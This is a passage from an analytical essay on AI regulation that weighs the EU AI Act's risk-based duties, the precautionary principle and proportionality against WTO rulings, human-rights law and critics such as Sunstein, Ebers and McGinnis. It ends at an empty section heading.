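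Access Now described the first half of this loop when the Commission was planning to divide AI systems into high-risk and low-risk categories. It warned that dangerous systems wrongly classed as "low risk" would escape proper oversight, and that companies have an interest in playing down risks so they can develop their products.

Vargas and De Gregorio help explain why such a mistake might last. European medicines regulators require companies to hand over their data and then decide for themselves whether to approve a drug. Digital regulators depend on what companies choose to disclose, because the companies hold the data and understand how their systems work. These regulators typically intervene only after harm has occurred or a company has broken the rules. Neither Access Now nor Vargas and De Gregorio describe the complete loop, in which light duties keep the estimate low; it is an inference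 from these observations.

One reply is that companies do not always choose their own category. Dunn and De Gregorio point out that EU data protection law leaves much of the risk assessment to whoever processes the data, whereas the AI Act sets the categories itself, so a company can't reduce its duties under the Act just by being optimistic. But lawmakers can put a system in the wrong category, and they may never find out if nobody tests it.

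A better reply is that duties need not depend on observed risk. The AI Act sets a technical threshold for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Vargas and De Gregorio see an element of precaution in this threshold. A threshold of this kind can apply before anyone has seen a model do harm. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* recommends scaling duties to uncertainty as well as severity. This would also break the loop, because a lack of evidence would then lead to more testing. UNESCO's principle avoids the loop too, because it calls for a risk assessment wherever harm is possible.

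Howell (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the lack of evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about in advance. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications, and prefers rules for specific uses to general ones. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, because its makers can fix it after the first complaints, but it does not work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it.

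A government caught in the loop could still lawfully order a halt, but nobody would bring it the evidence that might persuade it to. This bias towards permission could last for years, and officials might mistake the lack of evidence for a sign of safety.

### What "acceptable" takes for granted

Kaminski thinks that risk regulation "typically assumes a technology will be adopted despite its harms". She calls it "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, because it tries to fix a technology so that people can use it and seldom begins by asking whether they should. The word "risk" contributes to this assumption. In Kaminski's account, people try to avoid a danger no matter what, but they take a risk for the sake of its benefits.

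Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, studied how this worked in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal had a "twin objective" of promoting the use of AI and addressing its risks. The Commission thought a lack of trust was holding AI back, and treated AI as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. Developers would make most of the judgements about what was acceptable, for many high-risk systems without an outside auditor, so companies would help decide whether their own products were safe enough to sell.

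Laux and colleagues were criticising the EU proposal, in a paper about AI in public services. Reading the same assumption into the OECD's phrase "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" is an inference, though a fairly natural one if "unreasonable" allows benefits to be taken into account.

The negotiations over the AI Act provide some further evidence. The Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the European Parliament wanted to consider what was "reasonably" acceptable. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found the Parliament's version more compatible with a proportionate regulatory burden. At least in that paper, proportionality was a reason to prefer the wording that leaves more room to consider costs.

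Still, the acceptable level of risk can be zero. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some practices because their risks are unacceptable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law to draw such lines. Laux and colleagues themselves quote the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, which treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. The group wrote that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form".

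The vocabulary of acceptable risk can therefore support the tilt claim but not the exclusion claim, because someone who starts by asking how to make a system acceptable will probably look for ways to fix it before considering a ban. The bans in the AI Act also concern practices whose harms are already familiar, such as some uses of emotion recognition. Druzin and colleagues note that the Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction, so its bans are no precedent for acting against an extreme but improbable harm.

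### Limits that nobody may weigh

Many of these critics want the law to start from people's rights instead of risks. Access Now argued that under a risk-based approach companies would weigh their own operational risks against people's fundamental rights, which "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". It said that some systems undermine rights in ways no safeguard can repair, and that the law should ban them.

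Other groups made similar demands. EDRi (2021), a network of European digital rights organisations, called in an open letter for a strong precautionary measure, a ban or moratorium on automated technologies in border and migration control until independent assessors had checked them for compliance with human rights. In November, Amnesty International (2021) published a joint civil-society statement calling for bans on several uses of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Leufer and Hidvegi, who had both worked at Access Now, renewed the criticism in 2024 and warned that other countries were likely to copy the EU's risk-based approach.

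These campaigners object to scaling rights protection to risk, but they do not reject the proportionality test. The November statement relied on it to oppose broad exceptions to the ban on remote biometric identification, on the grounds that they would undermine the "necessity and proportionality requirements" of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. So proportionality can also support a stricter rule. This argument works well against police cameras, where the state interferes with people's rights and has to justify itself, but it is harder to use against a private laboratory, where the state interferes by imposing the halt.

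Rights may also not fully escape the weighing. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that in EU digital law rights already work as tools of "risk management and interest balancing". If so, replacing the language of risk with that of rights might change few decisions. The right to life sets no threshold for how unlikely a catastrophe must be before the risk is acceptable, and a rule against any chance of killing someone, however small, would also close airports and hospitals.

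Red lines, defined in one source quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum as "specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross", are a partial solution. AI researchers and human rights experts have called for them at the global level. If the law forbade systems that copy themselves without permission, an inspector would only have to establish that a system had done so, without anyone estimating the chance of extinction in each case. But lawmakers would still have to justify the line when they drew it, and in the EU they would have to do so under the proportionality test.

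## The case that proportionality leaves room for strong precaution

EU lawmakers who draw a red line must show that it is proportionate. If they weigh a halt against the size of the danger, they need an estimate of that danger, which nobody can supply. Defenders of strong precaution instead start from the level of protection the authority has chosen, and ask only whether the halt goes further than that level requires.

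Suppose a government decides that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe must stay below one in a million. It asks experts how large the chance would be if companies kept training stronger models under close monitoring, and their answers run from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. The experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, but every answer is above the limit, so the government has grounds for something stricter than monitoring. With a limit of one in fifty, every answer would be below it and a halt would be unnecessary. If the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, for instance because one respected expert puts the chance at one in a billion when the limit is one in a million, the method gives no clear result until someone decides whose estimate counts.

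### Two decisions in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the fullest official account of this order. The Commission treats whether to act, and what level of risk is acceptable, as political decisions. General principles, such as proportionality and consistency with earlier measures, then govern how to act.

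The threshold for acting is fairly low. Officials have to identify a possible harmful effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. They should not treat the lack of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" of harm as a reason for inaction. They should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if that minority is credible and reputable, so a government need not wait for the expert who puts the probability at one in a billion to change their mind.

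Both rules help someone who fears an AI catastrophe, but the Commission wrote them for the environment and for human, animal and plant health, where scientists usually have a substance or a process to examine. A sceptic could object that arguments about AI systems nobody has built are not a scientific evaluation. Experiments on existing models partly answer this objection, but how much they reveal about later models is disputed.

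The Commission wrote that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. The passage concerns potential risks, so it is direct evidence that proportionality, at least as the Commission understood it, does not rule out strong precaution. The Commission added that officials may have few options when the assessment of a risk is incomplete. If nobody knows what dose of a chemical is harmful, an official can't set a safe dose and may have to ban the chemical. The same could happen with AI if nobody knows which abilities make a model dangerous, because a regulator could not set a sensible threshold.

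Officials should still consider less restrictive measures, such as tighter controls or provisional limits, but only ones that "achieve an equivalent level of protection". A company's offer of monitoring could therefore replace a halt only if it provided that level of protection. The guidelines do not settle who has to prove that it would.

The Commission also wanted officials to count harms that appear only after ten or twenty years or that fall on future generations. It reasoned that people can reduce a risk they pass on to the future only at the time of exposure, "that is to say immediately". This reasoning applies to a pollutant that builds up in soil, and also to an AI system that nobody could switch off after its release, which people could therefore control only beforehand. It is less clear how the rule applies to extinction, which would leave no future generations to harm.

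When officials compare the costs of acting and not acting, a measure must bring an overall advantage in reducing risk to an acceptable level. Officials should include an economic analysis where possible, but they may also consider how well each option works and whether the public accepts it. The Commission noted that a society may be willing to pay more to protect what it values highly. It also followed the EU courts in giving public health more weight than economic considerations.

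The priority for health helps a government answer a company that complains of lost profits, but it does not help much against a patient who says that a halt will delay a cure, because lives are at stake either way. The government would have to argue that the lives at risk from a catastrophe outweigh the lives that faster research would save, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

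The guidelines also limit strong precaution. Measures "must not aim at zero risk", so a government could not defend a halt by insisting on complete safety. The Commission also refused to require developers to prove their products safe as a general rule, although EU law already requires this for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Precautionary measures are provisional. They last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk too high for society to bear, and research must continue in the meantime.

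This last condition is awkward for a halt on AI, because some evidence about more capable models may come only from building them. A halt on all such work could prevent the research that might justify lifting it, so a provisional measure might last indefinitely. A government could reduce the problem by halting only the largest training runs and funding safety research on smaller models.

The Commission presented the guidelines as general guidance that does not change the treaties. They have weight as the Commission's considered view of how precaution and proportionality fit together, but a court could disagree.

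### Hormones in beef and diseases in salmon

The World Trade Organization (WTO) follows the same order in its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement. The agreement requires health rules that restrict trade to rest on scientific evidence, and exporting countries can challenge rules that do not. It is a useful comparison for AI because the WTO's judges have had to decide how strict a government may be when the science is unsettled.

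In one of the earliest disputes, the United States and Canada challenged the European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In August 1997 a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, found that the ban broke the agreement in three ways, according to a University of Reading summary. It did not rest on a risk assessment, it was inconsistent with the treatment of other substances that posed the same risk, and it departed from international standards.

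In 1998, the WTO Appellate Body confirmed that members may choose a more cautious level of protection than international standards imply. It wrote that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently when there is a risk of "irreversible, e.g. life-terminating, damage" to human health. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk. It accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists.

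CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones* reports that the Commission welcomed the WTO's hormones ruling as a victory for European consumers. The Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three main conclusions. But the third was enough to make the ban unlawful, because the Europeans had not based the ban on a risk assessment and the precautionary principle could not override that duty. The judges also refused to count the purely theoretical uncertainty that remains because science can never prove a substance completely harmless. Under this reasoning, a government that halted AI research merely because nobody can rule out a catastrophe would be in a weak position. It would be in a stronger one if it could describe how the catastrophe might happen and point to evidence for some of the steps.

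The clearest statement about the order of decisions came later in 1998. Australia had banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon since 1975 to keep fish diseases out of its waters, and Canada challenged the ban. Australia described its level of protection as "very conservative", meaning that it wanted very low but not zero risk. The panel instead inferred the level from the protection that the existing rules provided.

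The WTO Appellate Body called this an error. It held that choosing the level of protection is "a prerogative of the Member concerned". The level is an objective and the measure is an instrument for reaching it, so the choice of objective logically comes first. A government need not express the level as a number, but it can't define the level so vaguely that nobody can apply the rules. The Appellate Body also accepted that a government may choose zero risk, which the Commission's guidelines discourage.

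Choosing the level of protection before the measure can also work against a ban. Australia's ban on salmon imports allowed no risk, but its stated goal was only very low risk, so a milder measure might have been enough. A government that wants to defend a halt on AI has to choose a level of protection that only a halt can reach, and state that level in advance.

Under the SPS Agreement, a milder alternative defeats a measure only if it is reasonably available, reaches the chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. Canada could point to milder options, such as inspected and filleted fish, but nobody had properly evaluated how far each would reduce the risk of disease. The Appellate Body therefore declined to decide whether the ban was stricter than necessary. It could have assumed that a milder option would work as well, and did not, which is some evidence against the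 argument that a judge could strike down any halt by assuming that monitoring works equally well. However, the panel was partly to blame for the missing evidence, and the Appellate Body did not rule that an untested alternative can never succeed.

Australia lost anyway. It allowed imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which appeared to carry at least as high a risk of disease as Canadian salmon. Atik (2004), in *The Weakest Link*, attributes the defeat to these inconsistent levels of protection. A government that halted AI work over a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe while permitting riskier research on viruses could expect a similar complaint. But the consistency requirement need not rule out strict precautions. Australia rewrote its import rules, and a later panel accepted nearly all of them.

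### How strict the choice may be

A government could abuse its freedom to choose a level of protection by picking one so strict that only a halt could meet it. The halt would then always pass the necessity step. EU law still has the balancing step as a check, but that again involves the difficulty of weighing a certain loss against a catastrophe of unknown probability, so another way to tell a reasonable choice from an extreme one would help.

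According to the philosopher Daniel Steel in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), each version of the precautionary principle specifies how much evidence of harm it requires, how serious the harm must be and which precaution it recommends. One version might be: "If there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, stop the activity."

For Steel, a precaution is proportionate if it is consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would prevent the harm at lower cost. Lost profits therefore cannot rule out a halt under the version above, because they are not a catastrophe. They matter only in choosing among precautions that would all prevent one.

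Consistency is the harder condition to meet for AI. Suppose one country halts its research, and critics describe a plausible way for the halt itself to lead to disaster, in which less careful rivals take the lead and lose control of their systems. The version of precaution that justified the halt on a low standard of evidence now also recommends against it. The halt's defenders could require stronger evidence, but their own case might not meet that standard. Or they could propose a different measure, such as a halt by all the leading countries, which would remove that danger.

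Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar better known as a critic of precaution, proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), as Druzin and colleagues point out. It applies to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, he favours a large margin of safety and wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of achieving it. Druzin and colleagues read him as not requiring a cost-benefit analysis for them. He rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle in the same book, arguing that it is paralysing because it forbids both acting and not acting, each of which carries risks.

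Sunstein's principle applies because the probabilities are unknown. If everyone came to trust an estimate of one in a million, the principle would no longer apply and regulators would go back to the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Not knowing the probabilities therefore strengthens the case for precaution under this principle, whereas it tends to favour the developer under duties scaled to risk. The principle supports a margin of safety but does not fix its size, so whether it would justify a halt depends on what cheaper measures could achieve.

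### A power that nobody has to use

Governments that have the power to choose strict protection don't have to use it. The European Commission accepted in its guidelines that a "decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right". A government that wants investment from AI companies can choose a tolerant level of protection or avoid choosing one. If nobody orders a halt, the government may never have to say what level it has in mind.

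A government that doesn't state its level of protection could find it harder to tighten its rules later. In the salmon case, the WTO's judges wrote that a panel may infer an unstated level from the measures in force. If a court treated AI the same way, a government that had regulated lightly for ten years would appear to have chosen a low level of protection. It could still choose a higher one, but it would have to explain why.

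This objection supports the tilt claim but not the exclusion claim, because a government that decides against a halt still has the power to order one. The objection matters a great deal to people who want a halt, because they need a reason why a government must act. Several lawyers have tried to find one in existing law.

### From a power to a duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make this case most directly for AI, arguing from precaution and the right to life. Some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

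Druzin and colleagues class human extinction from AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, but argue that the alarm of many leading experts is enough to establish the serious threat that the precautionary principle requires. This inference is fairly sound. Expert alarm does not show that a catastrophe will happen, but the principle would have little use if it applied only to harms that scientists already agreed on.

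Druzin and colleagues also need the precautionary principle to bind states outside environmental law, and their own footnotes contain serious doubts that it does. In the hormones case, the WTO Appellate Body found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel added that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. Bourguignon (2015), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describes its status in international law as disputed. Druzin and colleagues reply that many treaties and courts have extended the principle to health, and that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. That is a good reason to extend it to AI, but it does not show that states have agreed to do so. The argument is stronger within the EU, whose courts recognised precaution in 2002 as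 a general principle covering public health and safety.

Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may only permit action, not require it. The Rio Declaration rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures, and the lawyer James Crawford read precaution as a justification for regulation. Druzin and colleagues prefer the view of Judge Cançado Trindade of the International Court of Justice, who thought the principle could be an obligation to act. They also cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution when it found against Romania. But the court faulted Romania for failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks or inform the public. A state could avoid that fault by studying AI risk and publishing its findings.

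The next step would be to require developers to prove their systems safe. Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the principle "has not yet received sufficient international support". In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not in itself reverse the burden of proof. But under the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 UN General Assembly resolution, activities should not proceed where their potential harms are not fully understood. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic also required countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes to report studies showing that the dumping would be safe.

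Druzin and colleagues would reverse the burden because the developer holds most of the information, which is a sensible reason. They conclude that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Given their concession, this is a proposal for what the law should be. It is very demanding, since hardly any technology has been fully understood before its sale. It would also leave a gap, because a dangerous model might escape from a laboratory before anyone tried to sell it.

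### The right to life

The right to life gives Druzin and colleagues a firmer basis, since it binds all states. People can also bring complaints about it to courts and committees. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the argument relies on the state's duty to protect people from others, including private AI developers.

The difficulty is how definite a threat must be before that duty arises. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required "a real and immediate risk" to life that the authorities knew or should have known about. An AI catastrophe of unknown probability would not meet that standard. Druzin and colleagues think the standard is too narrow for dangers to society as a whole. They rely on a general comment on the right to life by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil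 and political rights. In it, the committee extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorsed precaution on environmental matters.

They also cite the committee's 2022 decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by islanders threatened by rising seas, to argue that a threat ten to fifteen years away can still count. But the committee found violations only of other rights, not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The European cases on "dangerous activities" involved hazards close to people's homes, such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir, and engineers understood how those could kill. Applying the cases to AI that nobody has built yet is an argument by analogy, which a court could accept or reject.

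Druzin and colleagues also use proportionality against developers. A state may not take life by disproportionate means, and they argue that no aim of AI research could justify the extinction of humanity. That is surely true, but a developer would be defending a small chance of extinction, and a rule against any chance of a disproportionate outcome would forbid many ordinary activities. Their argument needs a limit on how likely such an outcome may be, and they don't give one.

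If every step succeeded, states would have a duty to regulate. The European Court of Human Rights has asked states for laws on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and has let them choose the means. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation to later work. Bourguignon reports that most experts think the precautionary principle does not call for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof. A state with a serious licensing system could therefore fulfil the duty without halting anything.

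### Diligence that tightens with risk

Due diligence, another duty in international law, may require more of states as the danger grows. States must make a proper effort to prevent harm, but they don't have to guarantee success. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied this duty to states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed, and held that riskier activities require stricter diligence. According to Druzin and colleagues, it also held that a state fails in this duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" because the evidence is incomplete. The situation resembles AI in one useful respect, since the duty fell on governments and contractors did the dangerous work.

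In a 2024 advisory opinion on climate change, the full tribunal found that states can be required to act to prevent marine pollution before there is scientific certainty, and that precaution is all the more necessary where damage may be serious and irreversible. In its own advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that the standard of diligence for the climate is stringent.

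Neither climate opinion dealt with an unlikely harm. Scientists agree that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but not that AI threatens humanity. A better fit for AI is a set of articles on cross-border harm that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, but an engineered virus or a wrecked power grid would qualify. Under the articles, a state should require prior authorisation for activities that carry such a risk and take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk.

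Due diligence is a duty on governments that scales with risk. If a clause calling for measures "commensurate to the risks" is read as a duty of this kind, it can be a reason to do more. A government that cited the low probability of a catastrophe would also have to consider its severity. But governments can show diligence through licences, inspections and emergency plans, so the duty would require a halt only if no lesser measure counted as a proper effort.

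### Protecting people too little

German constitutional law comes closest to applying proportionality to inaction. The usual test forbids the state to do too much, but where the constitution obliges the state to protect life, lawyers add a matching rule that forbids it to do too little, the *Untermaßverbot* (ban on insufficient protection). The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the term in its 1993 judgment on abortion. The rule would partly correct the imbalance that worries critics of proportionality, because a citizen could ask a court to review a failure to act.

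But the court applies this rule with restraint. It finds a violation only if the state has taken no protective measures, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall well short of the goal. A government that required safety tests, supervised the laboratories and could order a dangerous model off the market would probably pass, even if a halt would protect people better. A citizen who wanted more would have to show that these measures were completely inadequate. That requires evidence about how dangerous the models are, and the companies that build them hold most of it.

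## The case that benefits are weighed too little

Many companies, along with several lawyers and economists, say that anyone who wants to restrict an AI system only has to describe a harm, while nobody has to count the benefits the system would have brought. If they are right, AI rules are already stricter than proportionality allows, and a halt would take the same mistake much further.

### A law that lists only harms

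*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2024) argues that EU lawmakers broke the promise they made in Recital 26 of the AI Act, which presents the risk-based approach as the way to make the rules proportionate. Ebers follows the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in distinguishing four goals a risk regulator might have: removing all risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balancing the reduction against its cost.

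Ebers thinks that lawmakers who promise proportionality have committed themselves to weighing an AI system's benefits as well as its risks. He thinks they should also count the harm of using AI too little, which the European Parliament called a "major threat" in 2020. In his view, the AI Act deals only with the risks.

Ebers gives the example of a medical device that uses AI. Some opaque systems, whose workings nobody can fully explain, are more accurate than transparent ones. Suppose an opaque scanner misses 2 tumours in every 100 and a transparent one misses 5. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, requiring the transparent scanner would mean 300 more missed cases. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer defend the opacity by showing that the benefits outweigh the risk. The AI Act applies to many of the same devices, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act allows that defence.

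The argument that benefits are weighed too little depends on which goal the lawmakers chose. Under the Commission's guidelines on precaution, politicians choose an acceptable level of risk, and proportionality limits the means of reaching it. A law that takes this approach can be proportionate without giving each developer credit for the good its system does.

Lawmakers also considered benefits more than Ebers's criticism suggests. The ban on live facial recognition by police has exceptions for finding missing people and for terrorist threats, so lawmakers evidently considered the drawbacks of a complete ban. As Ebers notes, Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list, but he wants benefits to be a separate criterion that officials weigh against the risks. The Act's main gap is that it gives a company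 no way to argue that its own product does enough good to deserve lighter duties.

Ebers acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies. Its members would gain from lighter rules, but anyone can check whether the Act contains a benefit test. He also argues that risk regulation suits fundamental rights badly, because a practice either violates a right or does not. Campaigners like Access Now would accept this point, but it fits poorly with his wish to let benefits offset risks, since many of the risks the Act covers are risks to rights.

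### Waiting costs lives too

While Ebers objects to one law, Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected to strong precaution in general, arguing that it "leads in no direction at all". He was objecting to a rule that requires regulation whenever a danger to people or nature is merely possible, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation.

Suppose a hospital AI system could detect blood poisoning early and save 1,000 patients a year. A researcher describes a plausible way it might fail badly, though nobody has seen this happen. Under the strong rule, the regulator must keep the system out of hospitals until its maker proves it safe. If the proof takes three years, 3,000 patients die whom the system could have saved. The delay is therefore also a possible risk to health, and there is better evidence for it, so the same rule forbids the delay.

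Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they tend to fix on a bad outcome and forget how unlikely it is. If the system kills a patient, the family knows what to blame, but if a patient dies while the system is still in testing, the family will probably never hear of the system.

He also criticised the European Commission's view that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. He argued that a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage people's health.

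In the earlier example, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction saved 8,000 lives on average, which easily justified the halt. Counting the benefits lost to a halt can reverse this result. If the halted model would have saved 20,000 patients in the meantime, the halt leads to more deaths than it prevents. If the chance of extinction is instead one in 100,000, the halt saves 80,000 lives on average and is worthwhile again. Counting the patients therefore weakens the case for a halt, but whether the halt is justified still depends on a probability that nobody knows.

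In the same article, however, Sunstein wrote that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. The expected toll is one death, so he seems to have wanted more protection than that average would justify. He also accepted weaker versions of precaution, such as the Rio Declaration's, and suggested matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. He later proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

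A defender of strong precaution can also avoid the contradiction by applying the rule only to the worst catastrophes. A rule against human extinction, for example, does not forbid a delay that causes three thousand avoidable deaths. The halt would still have to pass Steel's consistency test.

### A danger that regulators cannot locate

Some critics go further and reject precaution for AI altogether. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Castro and McLaughlin propose an "innovation principle" instead. It starts from the view that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and carry little risk. Under this principle, governments should encourage innovation and design targeted solutions for specific problems "if they occur". When it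 announced the report, ITIF (2019) complained that some policies focused too much on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

Castro and McLaughlin are probably right about most innovations, but a halt would be aimed at the rare exception. If 999 inventions in 1,000 are harmless and the other could kill everyone, the usual record of innovation gives little reassurance about that one. If it did kill everyone, nobody would be left to design a solution.

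The American law professor John McGinnis addressed extinction directly in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that people fear AI because they imagine it with human motives. Evolution made humans put their own welfare first, but a machine need not develop the same way. He granted that an AI might be indifferent to people, but thought this much easier to correct than malevolence, because programmers could make the system take human values into account.

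He argued against a ban mostly because it would be hard to enforce. A nuclear bomb requires large facilities, but researchers could work on AI in a garage, and there are many possible routes to powerful AI, so inspectors could not check whether other countries were obeying a treaty. If the United States gave up the technology alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, a 2022 handbook chapter, he added that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, partly because the risks were neither imminent nor probable. In both works he wanted governments to fund safe AI instead.

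Most of McGinnis's argument concerns suitability and necessity, the steps of the proportionality test that come before balancing. A halt in one country fails the suitability step if it would not reduce the danger, and the necessity step if subsidies would protect people better. A judge who accepted McGinnis's claims would strike down the halt before weighing its benefits against its burdens.

But those claims have weaknesses. Only a handful of developers can now build the most capable models, and they need huge numbers of specialised chips to do it, so the garage is no longer a good comparison. Large data centres are easier to inspect than garages, although inspection may help less as training becomes cheaper. Developers also train their models instead of programming them line by line, and they have no reliable way to give a model the values they want.

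McGinnis's alternative also faces a difficulty he identified himself. He wanted panels of scientists to choose which projects to fund, much as they do in American medical research. If nobody can tell which research is dangerous, those panels can't either. He could answer that scientists know more than officials and that wrongly funding a project does less damage than wrongly banning one. The first point is plausible, but the second is false if the project leads to a catastrophe.

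Howell, who wrote the American Enterprise Institute report on AI and uncertainty, makes a related point in the AEI interview *Regulating AI*. She says testing gives people a fair idea of which dose of a medicine is unsafe, but nobody knows in advance which harms a new AI system might cause. She worries that precaution would therefore stop beneficial uses. The Commission's guidelines lead to almost the opposite conclusion, because an official who cannot identify a safe dose may have to impose a ban.

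An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, defends precaution in this situation through a rule called maximin. Under maximin, a government chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Extinction is worse than a few years of lost growth, so the rule favours a halt if only inaction could lead to extinction. If rival countries might cause extinction despite the halt, both policies have the same worst result, and maximin favours neither.

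In a recent economic version of the complaint, *The Folly of AI Regulation* (Yun, 2024) argues that a rule can prevent the harm it was written for and still leave society worse off because it slows innovation. Suppose a rule prevents €1 billion of fraud a year but costs a €18 trillion economy a tenth of a percentage point of growth, or €18 billion in the first year alone. This is a good argument against clumsy rules on fraud, but a weaker one against protection from extinction, because extinction would end growth too.

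More recently, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) made a "case for legal restraint" against the habit of answering each new technological threat with a new statute. It cites a count of more than 150 AI bills proposed in one two-year term of the US Congress. The count shows how keen politicians are to propose rules, but bills that never pass impose no regulatory burden.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) also want to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to act. They deny that safety must come at the expense of progress and look for policies that reduce risk with little effect on innovation. A halt could never be such a policy, but their strategy would make a later halt easier to carry out if the warning signs came early enough.

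### As far as possible, or as far as is reasonable

A narrower dispute concerns how far makers must reduce the risks of products that everyone agrees to allow. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, predicted that this would work badly, because the Commission had already tried a strict version of it on medical devices.

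In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce a risk, even though the standard leaned heavily towards safety. The standards body ISO, working with the Commission, then clarified that makers selling in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, with no "room for economic considerations".

The industry group for device certifiers reported that the change left people unsure where to stop. Some consultants advised companies to keep analysing costs, but in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as proof that a maker had done everything possible, and in practice the term meant something close to current good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw mainly on industry reactions, so their evidence is better on how companies responded than on whether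 patients became safer.

The same industry practice would be a poor guide for dangerous AI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, in order to keep up with OpenAI. If every leading company does this, the state of the art becomes less safe, and a company can meet the standard even if it is only as careful as its rivals.

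One approach is to ask what is reasonable, as courts do in negligence cases. It adds the effect on the activity's usefulness to the factors in Learned Hand's formula. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make cars almost useless. Lowering the power of a surgeon's electric cutting tool makes it safer, but with too little power it no longer cuts. EU medical device law now reflects this idea by defining "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the ratio of benefits to risks. The Commission copied the phrase into its AI proposal but left out the definition.

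Reasonableness can also make the rules stricter. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think nobody should put a system into use if it is still too dangerous for the good it does after everything technically possible has been done to make it safer. They also want decision-makers to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution, and suggest the British standard of reducing risk until more safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. They think this standard would suit AI because some of its worst risks are improbable. These critics of the Commission's wording therefore want costs to be considered, but given less weight than safety.

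### What Article 9 says now

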